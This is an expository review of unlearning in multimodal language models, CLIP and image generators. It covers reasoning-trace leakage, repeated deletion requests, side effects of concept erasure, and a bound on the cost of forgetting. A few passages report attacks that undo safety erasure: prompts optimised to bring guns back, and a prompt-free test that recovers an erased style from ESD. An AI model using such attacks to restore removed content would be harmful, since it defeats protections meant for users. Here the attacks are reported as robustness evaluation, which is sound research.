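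Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An unlearning update can change the answer without removing a private fact from these steps. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added written reasoning to MLLMU-Bench to measure this leakage and the damage to reasoning.

The leakage score gives equal weight to exact matches and to cases where an AI judge thinks the reasoning implies the fact. If the model should forget that someone lives in Japan, "He lives in Tokyo" is not an exact match but still reveals the country. Separately, a judge checks three times whether the reasoning about other people is valid and supported by the evidence, and the majority verdict is used.

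When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to forget 5 per cent of the people, its leakage score was 82.4 per cent before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 73.2 per cent and MMUnlearner lowered it to 75.9 per cent. The final answers also changed little, as multiple-choice accuracy on the forgotten people fell only from 60.7 per cent to 54.4 per cent with gradient ascent and 56.8 per cent with MMUnlearner. Most of this leakage therefore reflects weak forgetting in general.

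Every method that changed the weights reduced the quality of the model's reasoning. R²MU, which was designed for text-only reasoning models, reduced it the most. It disturbs the internal vectors the model computes while reasoning. Li, Yao and colleagues often saw the model repeat "wait" or "thinking" after this kind of training.

Their own method, R-MUSE, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the internal vectors while the model answers. It finds a direction $v$ that separates recalling the private fact from refusing to give it. It also compares detailed solutions with direct answers to find directions that support reasoning, and protects them. If $P$ projects a vector onto these protected directions, the basic change to an internal vector $h$ is

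$$\Delta h = (I-P)\,v v^{\top}h$$

The factor $I-P$ removes the part of the change that would interfere with reasoning. R-MUSE also doesn't apply the change to questions that appear unrelated to the forgotten people. In the same Qwen test, R-MUSE lowered leakage to 48.2 per cent and multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten people to 32.5 per cent, while accuracy on retained people stayed at about 54 per cent. When the researchers turned off both safeguards, accuracy on retained people fell to 34 per cent.

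Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results from R-MUSE in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*. In their task, a model must stop retrieving private facts from a person's picture but still answer permitted text questions about that person. They built their own version of the reasoning data because that of Li, Yao and colleagues was not yet public.

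The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on longer answers. Answer overlap is the ROUGE-L score multiplied by 100. VKCR is the method Li, Tan and colleagues propose.

| Method | Answer overlap, forgotten people | Leaks in reasoning (%) | Invented facts in reasoning (%) | Harmless reasoning preserved (%) | Answer overlap, retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1 | 98.9 | 22.5 | 97.6 | 68.9 |
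| Gradient difference | 70.8 | 66.6 | 56.1 | 84.9 | 65.0 |
| NPO | 54.5 | 86.9 | 38.4 | 79.2 | 51.4 |
| R²MU | 17.4 | 54.2 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 19.4 |
| MMUnlearner | 69.9 | 88.3 | 32.7 | 91.8 | 66.7 |
| R-MUSE | 71.8 | 96.2 | 24.7 | 94.6 | 67.1 |
| VKCR | 31.3 | 35.3 | 21.3 | 94.8 | 59.4 |

R²MU shows most clearly that a fact can survive in a model's reasoning after the answer has changed. It reduced answer overlap by about three quarters, but more than half of the model's reasoning still leaked the target. It also damaged answers about people the model was meant to remember almost as much as answers about those it was meant to forget. Gradient difference reduced leakage by about a third and more than doubled the rate of invented facts, so some of the reduction probably came from replacing true details with false ones.

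VKCR tries to prevent both problems. It finds the first point where the model's reasoning uses the private fact or makes something up, then trains the model to avoid that continuation and favour one based on the remaining evidence. Removing the part that discourages invented facts raised their rate from 21 to 59 per cent.

VKCR still lowered answer overlap for retained people by 9.5 points. After VKCR, reasoning also leaked private facts in 69 per cent of multiple-choice questions, about twice the rate for longer answers. The two papers report different results for R-MUSE. Li, Yao and colleagues found that it cut leakage in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 78.5 to 38.5 per cent, while Li, Tan and colleagues saw almost no change. The two groups used different reasoning data and scoring methods, and each found that its own method worked best.

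LLaVA-1.5 is not a reasoning model, which limits what these experiments can show about newer systems. Li, Tan and colleagues also tested VKCR on R1-Onevision-7B-RL, which was trained to reason, and found that it again reduced both leaks and inventions.

### Repeated requests

A company that receives deletion requests over several months may have to update the same model many times. In *ICU-Bench*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 successive requests, each covering seven invented people. They first trained two models on 1,000 medical reports and employment contracts. Each later update started from the model the previous one produced.

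The table shows scores on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about pictures. The original scores were 76.8 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 69.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. MANU is the method that removes selected neurons.

| Model and method | 1 request | 10 requests | 20 requests | 50 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, gradient difference | 65.8 | 54.5 | 53.7 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen, MANU | 67.9 | 63.5 | 64.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
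| Qwen, MMUnlearner | 76.3 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA, gradient ascent | 69.7 | 23.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA, gradient difference | 67.2 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 63.6 |
| LLaVA, MANU | 60.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA, MMUnlearner | 67.4 | 61.7 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 12.1 |

NPO barely changed this score after one request, but by the tenth request both models had either become unstable in training or collapsed. Gradient ascent left LLaVA's score intact after one request but had destroyed most of the model's general ability by the tenth.

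If each update preserves 99 per cent of an ability, only 37 per cent remains after 100 updates. But the losses in ICU-Bench were not this regular. With MANU, Qwen's score stayed near 64 for the first 20 requests, then fell to 10 by the fiftieth. With MMUnlearner, LLaVA's score fell from 53 to 12 between the fiftieth and hundredth requests. So a developer can't safely predict the later damage from the first few updates.

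The general test also missed damage to the model's knowledge of retained people. After 100 requests, MMUnlearner had lowered Qwen's VQAv2 score by only about nine points, but accuracy on picture questions about retained people had fallen from 88.1 to 42.7 per cent. Accuracy on the latest people to be forgotten had fallen from 89.1 to 33.3 per cent, so most of this apparent forgetting may have been general damage to what the model had learned from the documents.

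Wang, Mei and colleagues also rated longer answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, regardless of whether the answers were true. After 100 requests, MANU scored about 0.45 for both forgotten and retained people, which suggests that its low accuracy on forgotten people came partly from broken language. MMUnlearner's answers remained fluent, scoring 1.8 for both groups, but some facts it had suppressed earlier came back. Its accuracy on previously forgotten people rose by an average of 5.5 points between successive checks, with any falls counted as zero.

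### Models that match images to captions

Unlearning can distort how CLIP and similar models match pictures and text, though it can't make them produce gibberish because they don't write answers. *SALMUBench* (Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez, 2026) tested this with two models trained from scratch on the same 400 million image-caption pairs. One was also trained on 60,000 pairs linking 774 invented people to private details such as phone numbers and jobs. The other, called the clean model, shows what successful removal should look like.

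The researchers used each method to try to remove all the facts about some people and half the facts about others. They then tested the model on two sets of private facts that the methods could not use. One set was about different people, and the other contained the remaining facts about the people in the second group. An ideal update would leave the model's knowledge of both sets unchanged.

The retrieval score in the table is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct caption among 2,001 choices. The middle three columns give the average cosine similarity between pictures and their correct captions. General ability is a model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. VLUnlearn is a version of MultiDelete, and CLIPErase is a method designed for CLIP.

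| Model or method | Retrieval, forgotten facts | Similarity, forgotten facts | Similarity, other facts about the same people | Similarity, facts about other people | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.236 | 0.322 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.638 |
| Clean model | 0.001 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.633 |
| Harmless captions | 0.055 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.629 |
| Shuffled captions | 0.004 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.548 |
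| Gradient ascent | 0.009 | 0.055 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.630 |
| VLUnlearn | 0.001 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.638 |
| CLIPErase | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.634 |

VLUnlearn and CLIPErase suppressed retrieval to the clean model's level and hardly changed general ability. Selvas-Sala and colleagues criticise CLIPErase for also weakening links it should have kept, and conclude that it removed a broad pattern of private captions instead of individual facts. Judging by their figures, VLUnlearn seems to have done the same less severely. Its similarity scores for forgotten and held-back facts both fell from about 0.32 to 0.21. None of the methods in the table lowered similarity much more for the forgotten facts than for the others.

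These figures show that a model can score normally on ImageNet despite a large change close to the target. They don't prove that the model lost all the held-back facts, because similarity could fall for every caption without changing which one ranks first, and the researchers did not report retrieval for the held-back sets.

More training often increased the damage. The supplement to *SALMUBench* reports that training on shuffled captions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 0.638 to 0.587 once the model had processed as many pairs as the forget set contains, and to 0.432 after 20 times as many. Training on harmless captions caused less damage but did not reach the clean model's retrieval score at any learning rate tested.

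They also applied four methods to the clean model, which had no private facts to forget. Gradient ascent lowered the average similarity between the invented people's pictures and their private captions from 0.142 to −0.114. A method that directly minimises this similarity lowered it to −0.371 and reduced ImageNet accuracy from 0.633 to 0.611. In these cases, the training itself caused the damage.

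## Erasing concepts from image generators and what is lost with them

Concept erasure changes the noise that an image generator predicts for prompts naming an unwanted object, style or person. It can't work by lowering the probability of a word, as unlearning in a language model can, because the generator doesn't output text. Other prompts use the same weights, so their images can change too.

### A new target for the noise prediction

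To make a picture, the usual program runs the model twice at every step on the same noisy picture $x_t$, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes. The program multiplies it by a guidance scale $g$, often 7.5:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, t) + g\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)]$$

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, reversed this push and trained it into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), takes its name from the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The aim is a model in which a picture $x$ becomes less likely the more strongly the original model links it to the concept:

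$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The multiple $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x) = P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Substituting this and taking the gradient of the logarithm with respect to the picture removes $P(c)$, which doesn't depend on $x$:

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x) - \eta\,[\nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta_0}(x)]$$

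For a noisy picture, each of these gradients equals a noise prediction multiplied by the same negative number. That number cancels and leaves the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, t)]$$

Suppose that, at one point in the picture, the original model predicts 0.2 without the concept and 0.5 with it. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is $0.2 - (0.5 - 0.2) = -0.1$. With $\eta = 3$, it is −0.7. Guidance then magnifies the change. At a scale of 7.5, the original prediction becomes $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. After an update with $\eta = 1$, it becomes −2.05, provided the prediction for the empty prompt is still 0.2, so the concept's name now shifts the prediction by the same amount as before but away from the concept.

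ESD requires only the name of the concept. The model being trained generates partly denoised images from that name, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies both predictions used to compute the target. Training then reduces the squared difference from that target over 1,000 steps. Unlike gradient ascent, which has no such bound, ESD minimizes a loss that can't fall below zero, but the loss has no term for preserving what the model should keep.

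Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects from an image generator, one at a time, and had a classifier label 500 pictures of each object. On average, erasing an object reduced the share of its pictures that the classifier recognised from 78.2 to 12.6 per cent, but it also reduced the share for the other nine objects from 78.2 to 63.2 per cent. Erasing "French horn" lowered the share for the other nine to 49.4 per cent. Erasing "church" left 54.2 per cent of church pictures recognisable, because the model sometimes removed only details such as crosses.

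Raising $\eta$ harms other concepts more than it improves erasure. Erasing nudity with $\eta = 1$ removed 83 per cent of cases and reduced accuracy on pictures of objects by 7 per cent. With $\eta = 10$, it removed 92 per cent and reduced accuracy by 34 per cent.

### Substitutes, layers and selected weights

Other methods give the model something to draw instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of mapping "Van Gogh" to "Artist". If $s$ is the substitute, the loss is

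$$\ell_{\text{sub}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(x_t, s, t)\big\rVert^2$$

If the original model predicts 0.3 for the substitute in the example above, that becomes the target and the guided prediction is 0.95, so the prompt still produces a definite picture. Developers usually add a second term to preserve a list of other concepts. *TEA* (2026) uses several substitutes per concept. For explicit content, it pairs each of 50 prompts with five harmless prompts of similar meaning.

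Developers also choose which layers to change. Cross-attention layers link the words of a prompt to regions of the picture, while other layers contribute to the picture regardless of the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues found that changing only cross-attention removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and barely affected other painters. Changing the other layers also removed some of his style from other painters' pictures. They preferred this broader effect for nudity, since many prompts produce nudity without mentioning it. On 4,703 test prompts, the number of pictures with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134.

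SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, selects individual weights by their gradients. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISUALERASE*, use a version of this idea for nudity. They score each weight $\theta_i$ by the average size of the erasure loss's gradient,

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{erase}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

and train only the top 10 per cent of the weights outside cross-attention. Unlike MMUnlearner's mask for text-answering models, this score ignores how much a weight matters to what the model should keep.

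Xiang and colleagues also tested SalUn, which completely suppressed nudity with ordinary prompts but raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 14.0 to 31.1. FID compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Weight selection probably did not cause the increase; SalUn's loss or settings are more likely causes. When the researchers used their own loss, training every weight outside cross-attention gave an FID of 16.7, and training only the selected tenth gave 15.5.

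### Training on pictures as well as prompts

An erasure method that trains on one name for a concept may miss other descriptions of it. Adding pictures of the concept widens the coverage, but the pictures also contain hands, backgrounds and shapes that belong to other concepts, so training on them can damage those concepts too. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present TICoE, which they designed to widen the coverage without this damage.

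TICoE keeps ESD's target and changes the inputs. A language model writes many descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each step, the method combines their text vectors $e_i$ in random proportions:

$$e = \sum_i w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The mixed description always lies between the descriptions it combines. The original generator also makes 200 pictures of the concept. TICoE adds noise to one of them, and a small added network combines the picture's features at three resolutions. The frozen and trained models then both predict noise for this picture and the mixed description.

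Li and colleagues tested neighbouring concepts, which resemble the target or appear in similar settings. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the requested neighbour was still recognisable. Co-Erasing is an earlier method that also trains on pictures.

| Method | Phone, after erasing "gun" | Camera | Umbrella | Dolphin, after erasing "tench" (a fish) | Whale | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
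| Original model | 98.0 | 92.5 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| ESD | 79.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 94.5 | 75.6 | 75.9 |
| UCE | 93.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 75.6 | 59.6 |
| Co-Erasing | 53.1 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 87.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 |
| TICoE | 95.9 | 92.1 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |

Co-Erasing shows that pictures can make the damage much worse. TICoE avoided nearly all of it and also suppressed guns more thoroughly than ESD. In two tests, prompts optimised to bring guns back succeeded 2 and 4 per cent of the time against TICoE, compared with 20 and 47 per cent against ESD. It isn't clear which of TICoE's components protects cameras, because Li and colleagues measured only erasure and general quality when they removed the components one at a time.

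VisualErase, the method of Xiang and colleagues, replaces the target itself. The researchers edit each training picture so that the concept disappears and the rest stays much the same. A Van Gogh painting becomes a realistic scene with the same layout, and Taylor Swift's face becomes that of an invented woman with the same pose. Let $z$ be the original picture in the generator's internal form and $z'$ the edited one. Adding noise $\epsilon$ gives $z_t = \alpha z + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ depend on the step. The new target is the noise prediction that would lead from $z_t$ to the edited picture:

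$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha z'}{\sigma} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}(z - z')$$

If $z = 1$, $z' = 0.4$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, the noisy value is 0.86 and the target is 0.9. Subtracting $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ from the noisy value leaves 0.32, which is 0.8 times the edited value $z'$. Where the original and edited pictures are identical, the target is the true noise, as in ordinary training.

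VisualErase trains both the prompted and the unprompted prediction towards this target. Using a test that needs no prompt, Xiang and colleagues recovered Van Gogh's style from the original model in 76 per cent of cases, from ESD in 60 per cent and from VisualErase in none. When VisualErase trained only the prompted prediction, its figure was 66 per cent. The ESD result counts against the claim Gandikota and colleagues made in 2023 that users could not get around ESD even with access to the weights.

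Changing the unprompted prediction is risky because guidance uses it for every picture. When the researchers trained both the prompted and unprompted predictions without a retention term, FID rose from 14.0 to 22.0. Adding a term that holds the model's predictions for the edited pictures at their original values brought FID down to 14.7. The researchers measured FID on captions of everyday photographs, and the edited pictures for Van Gogh are also realistic scenes, so neither shows whether the model can still paint like Monet.

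Erasure scores also depend on the detector. In one nudity test, the detector NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases from VisualErase, while the researchers' own evaluator found no recognisable nudity in any of them. The researchers attribute the difference to NudeNet wrongly flagging things such as male torsos and suits of armour. By NudeNet's count, VisualErase did slightly worse on this test than an earlier method, STEREO.

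### Erasure in flow-based generators

Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3, predict a velocity, the direction from a clean picture towards noise. If the noisy picture is $x_t = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$, the velocity is

$$v = \epsilon - x = \frac{\epsilon - x_t}{1-t}$$

For a given noisy picture, changing the noise prediction therefore changes the velocity proportionally, and ESD's target keeps the same form with $v$ in place of $\epsilon$. The choice of layers is harder to transfer because Stable Diffusion 3 processes words and image patches together in shared attention layers and has no separate cross-attention layers.

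*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that erasure works on this model. Its method, CeFlune, raised the average erasure score from 31.4 to 96.8 per cent and lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 25.4 to 24.8. A pruning method erased slightly more, but its CLIP score was only about 15. SalUn reached 92.8 per cent with a CLIP score of 25.8, slightly above the original model's, so SalUn does not inevitably produce the poor quality seen in the test by Xiang and colleagues.

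Researchers have also erased objects from the video generator Wan2.2. In *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), the average aesthetic score across ten erased objects fell from 0.60 to 0.52 with one earlier method and to 0.58 with the paper's own. These scores measure the output's general appearance. Most detailed tests of neighbouring concepts still use 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Neighbours, subtypes and wandering attributes

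Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, examined how erasing a concept affects related concepts. They combined 79 everyday objects from 11 categories with three sizes, three colours and three materials. A prompt could also omit any of these attributes, so each object had $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with default settings, and generated four pictures per prompt. They used CLIP and three vision-language models to check what the pictures showed.

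By their definition, erasing "car" should also erase "red car" and leave "bus" alone. The table gives CLIP's results in per cent. The last column comes from prompts that name two objects and give an attribute to the erased one, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". It shows how often the other object had the attribute.

| Method | Erased concepts and their variants still drawn | Other concepts drawn correctly | Attribute on the wrong object |
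|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Every method failed to erase the target concept fully and also damaged concepts it should have preserved. With each method, the model still produced a red bird after "bird" was erased, but could not produce a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased. Among the concepts to be preserved, accuracy was lowest for those closest to the target. ESD and AdvUnlearn, which fine-tune the generator, did no better than UCE and RECE, which calculate the new weights directly. The paper's discussion of its limitations describes the study as excluding fine-tuning methods, even though it tested these two.

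Subtypes survived especially well when the target was a whole category. After "vehicle" was erased, prompts for particular vehicles still produced one 92 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent before. In seven of the 11 categories, the figure stayed above 80 per cent with all six methods. This is a failure for someone who wants no weapons in a children's app, since rifles must go too, but a developer who erases "vehicle" may not have meant to remove bicycles. Erasing an object's 63 variants one after another suppressed the object better than erasing them all at once.

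Attributes that move from the erased object to another are harder to interpret. If a model no longer responds to "bench", the word "wooden" can only apply to the bird. A generator that had never learned about benches might also produce a wooden bird. The picture is wrong for the user in either case, but Saha and colleagues had no such generator for comparison, so they can't separate damage from the ordinary effect of an unknown word.

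### Following a prompt after erasure

In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity erased on harmless prompts unrelated to nudity, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The composition score below is an average over eight skills, including colour, counting and spatial arrangement. ADV is a method that uses adversarial training.

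| Method | Nudity suppressed (%) | Composition score | Both objects drawn (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.321 | 35.1 | 17.9 |
| SPM | 59.0 | 0.322 | 32.3 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.324 | 26.8 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.287 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.321 | 34.3 | 18.3 |
| ADV | 100.0 | 0.203 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100.0 | 0.166 | 3.5 | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100.0 | 0.052 | 0.3 | 73.1 |

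Much of this damage did not show up in FID, because a set of images can look realistic overall without matching the prompts. ADV's composition score fell by more than a third while its FID rose by only 0.6. ESD's FID also hardly changed, but its images contained both requested objects about a third less often.

Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and composition. ACE fits this pattern poorly because it suppressed nudity almost completely and kept its average score. Its score for placing objects beside or above each other did fall by 31 per cent, though the original model was already weak at this.

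This study and the one by Saha and colleagues report very different results for SPM. After SPM erased nudity, the edited model drew single objects correctly 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the original model. After it erased an object, the edited model drew other concepts correctly only 53 per cent of the time. Similarity to the erased concept probably explains most of the gap, because a blue chair has much more in common with a blue couch than a banana has with nudity.

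Erasing nudity can also damage a model's ordinary pictures of people, because the two concepts are closely related. Komaei Koma and colleagues removed the sexual content from the 200 test prompts, so that "a naked man" became "a man". The score for how well the images matched these new prompts fell by 2 per cent with UCE, 9 per cent with ESD and 74 per cent with SalUn.

### Who bears the damage

A simplified cross-attention layer shows how a developer's choices direct the damage. The layer multiplies each concept's text vector by a matrix $W$. Let every text vector have length 1, and let $c$ be the target and $s$ the substitute. The smallest change to $W$ that makes the target produce the substitute's output is

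$$\Delta W = (Ws - Wc)\,c^{\top}$$

For any other concept $n$, the output shifts by $(Ws - Wc)(c \cdot n)$. The damage therefore grows with the distance between the outputs for the target $c$ and the substitute $s$, and with the overlap between $n$ and $c$.

Now suppose the developer also requires the output for a concept $p$ to stay the same. The change has to use only the part of $c$ that is at right angles to $p$, which is $q = c - (c \cdot p)\,p$. To move the target just as far, it needs a larger multiple of this smaller vector:

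$$\Delta W = (Ws - Wc)\,\frac{q^{\top}}{q \cdot c}$$

Suppose the target concept is "corgi", which overlaps with "poodle" by 0.8 and with "fox" by 0.5. "Poodle" and "fox" overlap by 0.2. The table shows each concept's shift as a percentage of the shift in "corgi".

| Concepts to preserve | Corgi | Poodle | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Poodle | 100 | 0 | 94 |

Protecting the poodle almost doubles the damage to the fox. The effect should be weaker in real models, because many layers contribute and the protection is only approximate. But a list of concepts to preserve can still shift damage onto concepts the developer left out. A list of artists' styles will probably include famous painters, which leaves less well-known ones unprotected.

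In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested the effect of the substitute by erasing ten concepts, including "corgi" and "ambulance", with the same algorithm and settings and varying only the substitute. The table gives suppression and damage as the percentage by which the model's response to a concept fell from its original level.

| Type of substitute | Example for "corgi" | Suppression of target | Damage to neighbours | Damage to unrelated concepts |
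|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same concept | Welsh corgi | 4.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Looks similar | Shiba inu | 10.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| General or empty | Dog | 12.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Sibling with different features | Poodle | 15.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated | Airplane | 25.3 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Neighbours of the erased concept were damaged six to ten times as much as unrelated concepts, whatever the substitute. Distant substitutes erased the most and did the most damage, as the simplified layer predicts. Using a sibling concept as the substitute did the least damage to neighbours for each point of suppression.

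The choice of substitute can also shift the damage from related concepts to pictures in general. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues erased nudity with the algorithm SPEED, using three different substitutes. Before erasure, NudeNet detected 647 exposed body parts in the model's pictures, and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, was 31.3 on everyday captions. Using an empty prompt as the substitute lowered these figures to 265 and 27.0, "a person wearing clothes" to 75 and 30.3, and a detailed description of a gardener in overalls to 15 and 28.3. The gardener description removed the most nudity, but unrelated pictures matched their prompts less well than with "a person wearing clothes".

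### The method builders' reply

Developers of these methods reply that much of the damage comes from crude choices, which better ones avoid. SELECT has a language model suggest siblings of the target, then chooses one as the substitute and adds others to the list of concepts to preserve. With SELECT, the target was still recognisable in an average of 0.5 per cent of pictures across nine objects, compared with 35.6 per cent when SPEED used a fixed general substitute. Recognition of neighbours was 92.5 per cent with SELECT and 91.6 per cent with the fixed substitute. TICoE's results for cameras and goldfish also support the developers' argument.

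How far these results extend to other concepts depends on whether training had already protected the ones in the test.

| Test | What training protected | Concepts in the retention test | Did training protect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, objects | Nothing | Nine other objects | No |
| TICoE, "gun" and "tench" | Nothing | Six neighbours | No |
| VisualErase | Edited copies of its training pictures | Everyday captions | No, but no close neighbours tested |
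| SELECT, objects | Up to five neighbours per target | Three to five neighbours per target | Probably, since the paper lists one set per target |
| SELECT, celebrities and artists | 100 people or styles | The same 100 | Yes |

For celebrities and artists, SELECT's retention score measures only how well people and styles on the protection list were preserved. Protection was incomplete even for these. With the algorithm MACE, a face detector recognised the protected celebrities in 76.9 per cent of pictures, down from 92.6 per cent with the original model. Zhang and colleagues left the usual neighbours off the list in these experiments because some of them were also to be erased.

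TICoE provides better evidence, because its training included no cameras or goldfish. But Li and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the same kind of preservation measure that they report. The score fell from 92.1 to 74.6 per cent with 100 training pictures instead of 200, and to 71.4 per cent when the picture features contributed less. Neighbouring concepts that weren't used to choose the settings might be preserved less well.

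None of these tests covers later changes to the model either, and *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) criticises the field for paying little attention to whether erasure survives further fine-tuning. A fairer test of damage to neighbouring concepts would be simple to run. Researchers could list a target's neighbours in advance, protect a random half of them, choose every setting using that half, and report results for the other half separately.

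## Is the loss unavoidable?

Some researchers think unlearning damages neighbouring knowledge because a model uses many of the same internal features for related people or objects, so it can't lose one without disturbing the others. Others blame crude updates and poor tuning. If they are right, the loss should keep shrinking as methods improve, whereas shared features would prevent any method from reducing it below a certain minimum.

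### A proof that forgetting has a cost

Chew and colleagues, who built the GEMMU benchmark, argue mathematically for such a minimum. In their Proposition 1, the score $s_t(\theta)$ measures knowledge of the target in a model with weights $\theta$, and $s_h(\theta)$ measures knowledge of other concepts that the model should keep. Each score could be the average log-probability of the correct answers. The target counts as forgotten once $s_t$ is at or below a chosen threshold $\tau$. The fall in $s_h$ measures the damage to knowledge of the other concepts.

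The first part of the proposition concerns injected knowledge, where fine-tuning adds a change $\Delta$ to weights $\theta_0$ that did not contain the facts. Subtracting $\Delta$ restores $\theta_0$, which already meets the threshold, and $s_h$ returns to exactly what it was before the injection, so nothing is lost.

This comparison leaves out anything else the model learned from fine-tuning. In MLLMU-Bench, a model learns about 500 invented people and may have to forget 50 of them. Restoring the earlier weights would also remove what it learned about the other 450.

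The second part concerns pre-trained knowledge. Here $\theta_0$ already contains the target, and there is no earlier version to go back to. The target score has to fall by at least $g = s_t(\theta_0) - \tau$. Let $d$ be the change in the weights and $\lVert d\rVert$ its length. The proof makes three assumptions about a region around $\theta_0$:

1. The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement, so $|s_t(\theta) - s_t(\theta')| \le K\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$.
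2. The model is already close to its best on the other concepts. A small change can improve their score at a rate of at most $e$, so $\lVert\nabla s_h(\theta_0)\rVert \le e$.
3. Movement in every direction carries a penalty that grows with the square of the distance, and $m$ sets its size:

$$s_h(\theta_0 + d) \le s_h(\theta_0) + \nabla s_h(\theta_0)\cdot d - \frac{m}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$$

By the first assumption, lowering the target score by $g$ requires a movement of at least $g/K$. By the other two, the retention cost $C$ of any movement satisfies

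$$C \ge \frac{m}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2 - e\lVert d\rVert = \lVert d\rVert\left(\frac{m}{2}\lVert d\rVert - e\right)$$

Chew and colleagues also require $e < mg/(2K)$, which makes the bracket positive even for the shortest movement that achieves the forgetting. A longer movement only raises the right-hand side, so the shortest one gives the minimum:

$$C \ge \frac{g}{K}\left(\frac{mg}{2K} - e\right) = \frac{m g^2}{2K^2} - \frac{e g}{K}$$

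With $K = 1$, $m = 0.4$ and $e = 0.05$, the minimum loss is $0.05 - 0.025 = 0.025$ when $g = 0.5$, and $0.2 - 0.05 = 0.15$ when $g = 1$. Doubling the forgetting therefore makes the minimum loss six times as large. The penalty only quadruples, but the possible improvement, $eg/K$, offsets half of it at $g = 0.5$ and only a quarter at $g = 1$. When $g$ is 0.25 or less, the formula gives no positive minimum.

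### The assumption that carries the result

The first two assumptions limit how fast the scores can change, but they still allow an update that lowers the target score and leaves the other score the same. The third assumption rules this out. With the numbers above, a step of length 1 in any direction must lower the other score by at least 0.15, even if the retained concepts don't use the weights that change.

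Projection methods look for the directions that this assumption excludes. Wang, Niu and colleagues restrict a LoRA update $BA$ to directions that retained pictures hardly use, which in effect assumes that $m$ is close to zero there. Their method protected retained people well in LLaVA-1.5 but less well in Qwen2-VL. Either Qwen2-VL had fewer of these directions, or the method didn't find them.

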